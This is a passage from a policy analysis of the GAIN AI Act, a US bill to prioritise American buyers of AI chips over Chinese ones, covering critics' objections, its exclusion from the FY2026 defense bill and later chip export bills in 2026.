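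The standalone bills mostly fixed this by allowing for "commercially standard" lead times. Brookings objected that regulators could still dispute what was standard, and could use hindsight against a company that had failed to foresee a shortage. Those risks are real, but much less serious than a permanent ban.

Neuffer also claimed that any American could halt an export indefinitely just by showing interest in the chips. This overstates the right of first refusal, because buyers had only 15 business days to claim the chips. But the condition on backlogs had no time limit, and the September amendment, unlike the standalone bills, did not require buyers to show that they were serious.

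The Senate text's condition on foreign competition applied whether or not chips were scarce, so it too could have blocked a sale of chips that no American buyer wanted.

Critics also objected that the bill would weaken Nvidia's bargaining position. The September amendment would have shown competitors the terms of each planned sale, which Neuffer warned would also raise antitrust problems. In December, Brookings argued that a Chinese company will offer less for chips, or buy elsewhere, if it knows an American buyer can take them at the last minute. By then the Senate's standalone bill no longer required sellers to publish prices or contract terms, which removed much of the problem. The risk of losing a deal also depends on scarcity, because a Chinese buyer has little reason to demand a discount if no American wants the chips.

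Some delay was unavoidable under the bill. The trade group ITI (2025), which represents 80 technology companies, argued that it would strain BIS. ARI could not easily dismiss this, because it had told Congress in 2024 that BIS was short of money and staff. For the H20, which already needed a license, the bill would have added the certification and a wait of about three weeks. The September amendment could have been more of a burden elsewhere, since by Neuffer's count it would extend restrictions to more than 140 countries.

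ARI's argument fails for the September text, which could have blocked sales to China even without a chip shortage. It is much stronger for the standalone bills, under which a company with plenty of chips would have faced some paperwork and a short delay.

### Research money, Chinese rivals and protectionism

Chip companies spend billions of dollars designing a chip before they sell the first one. Mario Ottero, an analyst at the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, argued in the group's *GAIN or Lose act?* that losing foreign customers would leave these companies less money for research. He cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found earlier export controls had reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by $130 billion. But those controls cut suppliers off from Chinese customers, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have sent the chips to an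 American buyer willing to pay for them.

If chips are scarce, as Allen argued, Nvidia can sell Americans the chips it does not sell to China and lose little revenue. The research objection is therefore strongest when chips are plentiful but the certification is still hard to make, as it would have been under the September text.

The American Action Forum cited estimates that South Korean, European and Taiwanese firms could take a total of $50 billion in sales from American firms. Those estimates must cover far more than AI chips for China. By the forum's figures, 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue and 24% of AMD's came from China, or about $23 billion combined.

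Critics also warned that the bill would help Chinese chipmakers. ITI argued that China's growing chip production was a direct reaction to American export controls, and Ottero cited research showing that Chinese firms hit by controls had filed many more patents. Supporters of controls reply that China would try to replace American chips whatever Washington did. Allen made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, though he was defending export controls in general, not this bill. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) points out that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment for making them. Allen accepted that controls had made Chinese companies keener to buy from domestic suppliers, but said that wanting better chips did not make China able to produce them.

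One of Allen's examples partly supports the critics. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a project involving more than 800 people to replace its American suppliers, because it feared future controls. A law that let Chinese companies buy only what Americans did not want would have given them the same reason to look elsewhere.

Still, Chinese AI chips were well behind American ones. Researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Feith (2026), who had signed the October letter, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's.

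The charge of protectionism is harder for ARI to answer. Howell objected that the bill would ration even chips too weak to threaten national security in order to benefit American customers. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* made the same complaint and called the bill a price control, although the bill set no prices. Carson and Cass presented the bill as "America First" economic policy that also dealt with security, and argued that the two goals overlap because AI has military uses.

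The concerns about supply and about helping China overlap, but the bill's test was whether Americans were waiting for chips, not what a Chinese buyer would do with them. Once the shortage ended, the bill would no longer have hindered H20 sales to China, even though ARI had asked the Commerce Department in April to restrict that chip because it would help Chinese AI developers catch up. If ARI was right about that, giving American buyers priority was a weak remedy.

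## Why was the provision left out of the defense bill, and what did ARI do next?

House and Senate negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final defense bill in early December 2025, after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Their opposition is the most likely reason, although the evidence is mostly circumstantial. In 2026 ARI turned to other bills, which aim to limit China's access to advanced chips whether or not Americans are waiting for them. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put three such bills into the next defense bill, but they had not released the text.

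### From the Senate's draft to a 77–20 vote

The GAIN AI Act entered the defense bill through a manager's amendment from Senator Roger Wicker, which the Senate released in draft on September 2, 2025. A manager's amendment collects changes that the senator in charge of a bill expects colleagues to accept, so its provisions don't need separate votes.

By late September David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to remove the provision, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration feared that the provision would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Sacks warned on X that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on US chips. He wanted Washington to ease export controls so that American companies could sell more widely, especially to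 allies.

Banks had been trying to win over the president's supporters. He called the provision "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast in September.

The Senate kept the provision and passed the defense bill 77–20 on October 9. Carson called the result "a major win". Washington Technology described the provision as part of a package of "noncontroversial" amendments, although the White House was trying to remove it. The 77 votes were for the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of how many senators would have backed chip limits against the president's wishes.

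The House had passed its own defense bill in early September. That bill did not contain the GAIN AI Act, although the House Rules Committee had received a companion amendment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. Supporters therefore needed House negotiators to accept a provision the House had not passed. The sponsors could fall back on the standalone bills of October 31 and November 6, but that route would be slow.

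### Who lobbied, and for what

In November, White House officials urged members of Congress to reject the measure, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). By then the sponsors had introduced narrower standalone versions, which addressed much of what Sacks had said about selling to allies. The White House's continued opposition suggests that it objected mainly to limits on sales to China, though the broader Senate text was still formally before the negotiators.

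At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Huang reportedly answered that he did not recall the comment. The $5 million figure is Banks' own and would be hard to check, because companies report their total federal lobbying spending each quarter without dividing it among bills.

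The technology industry was split over the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft supported it, as ARI did, while the Semiconductor Industry Association joined Nvidia in opposing it, Nextgov/FCW reported. Microsoft buys chips in huge numbers and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. It could probably also have used the standalone bills' exemption for trusted American companies. Its support does not show that it was short of chips, since its finance chief had denied this in October.

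### How the negotiators settled the text

On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the defense bill. Huang was in Washington that day, meeting President Trump and members of Congress.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* said that the House had "rejected" the measure and that negotiators sidelined it after Huang's meetings. Both statements go beyond the evidence. Bloomberg's source described a draft without the provision, not a House vote, and lawmakers could still have added the provision. The draft already existed when Bloomberg's report appeared at 12:50 p.m. Washington time, so Huang's meetings that day probably came too late to decide the matter, though Nvidia's earlier lobbying came early enough to matter.

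House and Senate negotiators agreed on a text without a formal conference committee, and the House put it into S. 1071, an unrelated Senate bill about moving a man's remains out of a Texas military cemetery. The House passed the result in the second week of December and sent it back to the Senate, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the intelligence committees, which negotiated one division of the law, gave their explanatory notes the same effect "as if" a conference committee had written them.

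This procedure left the GAIN AI Act's sponsors little chance to restore the provision to the bill. On December 11, Majority Leader John Thune moved to end debate on the House text and offered five amendments, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). They would only have set the law's effective date at one to five days after enactment. Majority leaders use such amendments to fill every available slot so that other senators cannot offer their own. President Trump signed the law on December 18, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

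### Was White House opposition the cause?

Nvidia's opposition to the bill is well documented, and press reports describe Sacks and other White House officials working against it. The claim that their pressure caused the provision's exclusion is an inference from the order of events. Bloomberg called the outcome a "lobbying win," which is an interpretation of the same events.

The House had never passed the provision, but that alone does not seem to explain why it was left out. The House had not passed the FIGHT China Act either, a measure to restrict American investment in Chinese military technology that was also in the Senate's defense bill. MeriTalk reported that the investment limits survived, and they became law as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the program.

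According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the final law also bars the Defense Department from using AI models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the negotiators were clearly willing to be tough on China. But the GAIN AI Act would have restricted sales that Trump had approved and from which he had demanded a share of the revenue.

The negotiators may also have been removing disputed AI provisions from a bill that had to pass. In the same week, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that the defense bill would not include preemption, a proposal to block state AI laws. ARI had fought preemption, along with state lawmakers, unions and parents' groups, so it won on this issue after losing on chips. The decision was a loss for Nvidia, which had prevailed on chips. Huang had used his December 3 meetings to tell lawmakers that differing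 state rules would hold back AI.

This second explanation is compatible with White House pressure, because the administration's opposition helped make the chip provision a risk to the bill. Carson celebrated the removal of preemption, telling MacKenzie in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that "Congress has gotten the message". ARI's release did not mention the GAIN AI Act.

### The H200 decision

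On December 8, five days after reports that the GAIN AI Act had been left out of the defense bill, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate that hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department had announced a case against a network that had allegedly smuggled $50 million worth of advanced chips to China. Warren suggested Huang's access to Trump as a possible reason for the decision and mentioned Nvidia's donation to the president's ballroom, but she gave no proof of a bargain.

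Warren asked Thune to schedule a vote on the GAIN AI Act or on the SAFE Chips Act, from Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons. The SAFE Chips Act would have prohibited the president from approving sales of advanced AI chips to China, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have blocked those sales only while American buyers were waiting for chips. Nvidia reportedly had unsold H200s at the time, but also unfilled orders for Blackwell chips. If the Senate text had been law, whether Nvidia could sell the H200s to China might have depended on whether the Commerce Department considered the two chips "comparable".

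Banks later claimed that the department's January 2026 rule on H200 exports incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. His claim is fair regarding the rule's supply test, but the rule includes no right of first refusal.

### ARI's chip policy in 2026

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills in 2026, ARI highlighted two it had endorsed (Rocco, *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*). The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay rewards to people who report chip smuggling to the Commerce Department. ARI argued that tips from around the world would extend BIS's reach.

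The MATCH Act also deals with the critics' objection that withholding American chips would help Chinese chipmakers. If those companies cannot buy the machines they need, they will find it harder to replace American suppliers.

ARI also supported a White House request for $215 million more for BIS, nearly seven times the increase that the group had sought in 2024. ARI wrote that public opinion "strongly supports this approach", but the poll results it cited were about other matters: 75% of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, and 76% were concerned about AI surveillance of citizens.

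On June 17, 2026, ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, signed a letter asking congressional leaders to put five measures into the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists 22 signers, with their affiliations "for identification purposes only", so the letter did not formally commit ARI. The signers asked for:

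- congressional review of advanced AI chip exports, similar to the review of foreign arms sales;
- a ban on Chinese companies' use of advanced American computing power through cloud services;
- location checks on advanced chips, and mandatory reports when a company suspects diversion;
- tighter allied and American controls on older chipmaking machines that China can still buy;
- penalties for distillation attacks, in which a developer sends an American model huge numbers of queries to copy its abilities.

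The GAIN AI Act was not on the list, although David Feith and Chris McGuire signed both this letter and the October 2025 appeal for the act. The signers wrote that Washington should not sell China high-end chips that Chinese companies cannot make themselves. The act would have let Nvidia apply to sell such chips once it had served its American customers. The June position is closer to Carson's April 2025 letter on the H20 than to the act.

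### Three chip bills in the next defense bill

In July 2026, Banks got another of his bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The act would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorized users remote access (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The department could not issue blanket approvals.

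The AI OVERWATCH Act keeps part of the GAIN AI Act, but the government, rather than the exporter, would make the certification, and American buyers would get no notice or right of first refusal. The strongest chips could not be exported to China even if no American buyer wanted them.

The Senate's draft was also due to include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item the senator reposted. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips abroad. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, since much of the best equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

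Banks presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as an endorsement of Trump's policy, because it would write existing restrictions into law. Trump had already lifted the restrictions on the H20 and the H200, and the act would also stop him from doing the same for Blackwell chips for 18 months. When the bills entered the draft, the administration had taken no public position on them, and many technology companies opposed all three. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused lawmakers of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

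The defense bill then stalled in the Senate for reasons unrelated to chips. On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate, citing the Iran war and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

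### Huang's testimony and the December 2026 agreement

In November 2026, a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips, strengthened the case for new limits. Huang briefly stepped down as chief executive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting China's access, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). His support mattered because the House had not backed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Lawmakers were also promoting the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad.

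Huang, back as chief executive, testified on December 3 at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing. He told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending chips to China, and did not believe that Megaspeed had done so (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). The GAIN AI Act would have done little about smuggling, because it set conditions for export licenses, which smugglers do not apply for.

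Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the three chip bills to the defense bill. According to Faisal, who cited Bloomberg on the timetable, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's approval was the last one needed. By then, the AI OVERWATCH Act had gained language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips and a 30-day period for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, work that an earlier version would have banned. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls.

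Nvidia had already stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Three days before the hearing, it said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

As of December 4, negotiators had not published the defense bill, so neither chamber had voted on the agreed text. The GAIN AI Act had failed at this stage in 2025, when the Senate had voted for it but the House had not agreed to it. The three new bills reportedly had the House's agreement, but they still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature.
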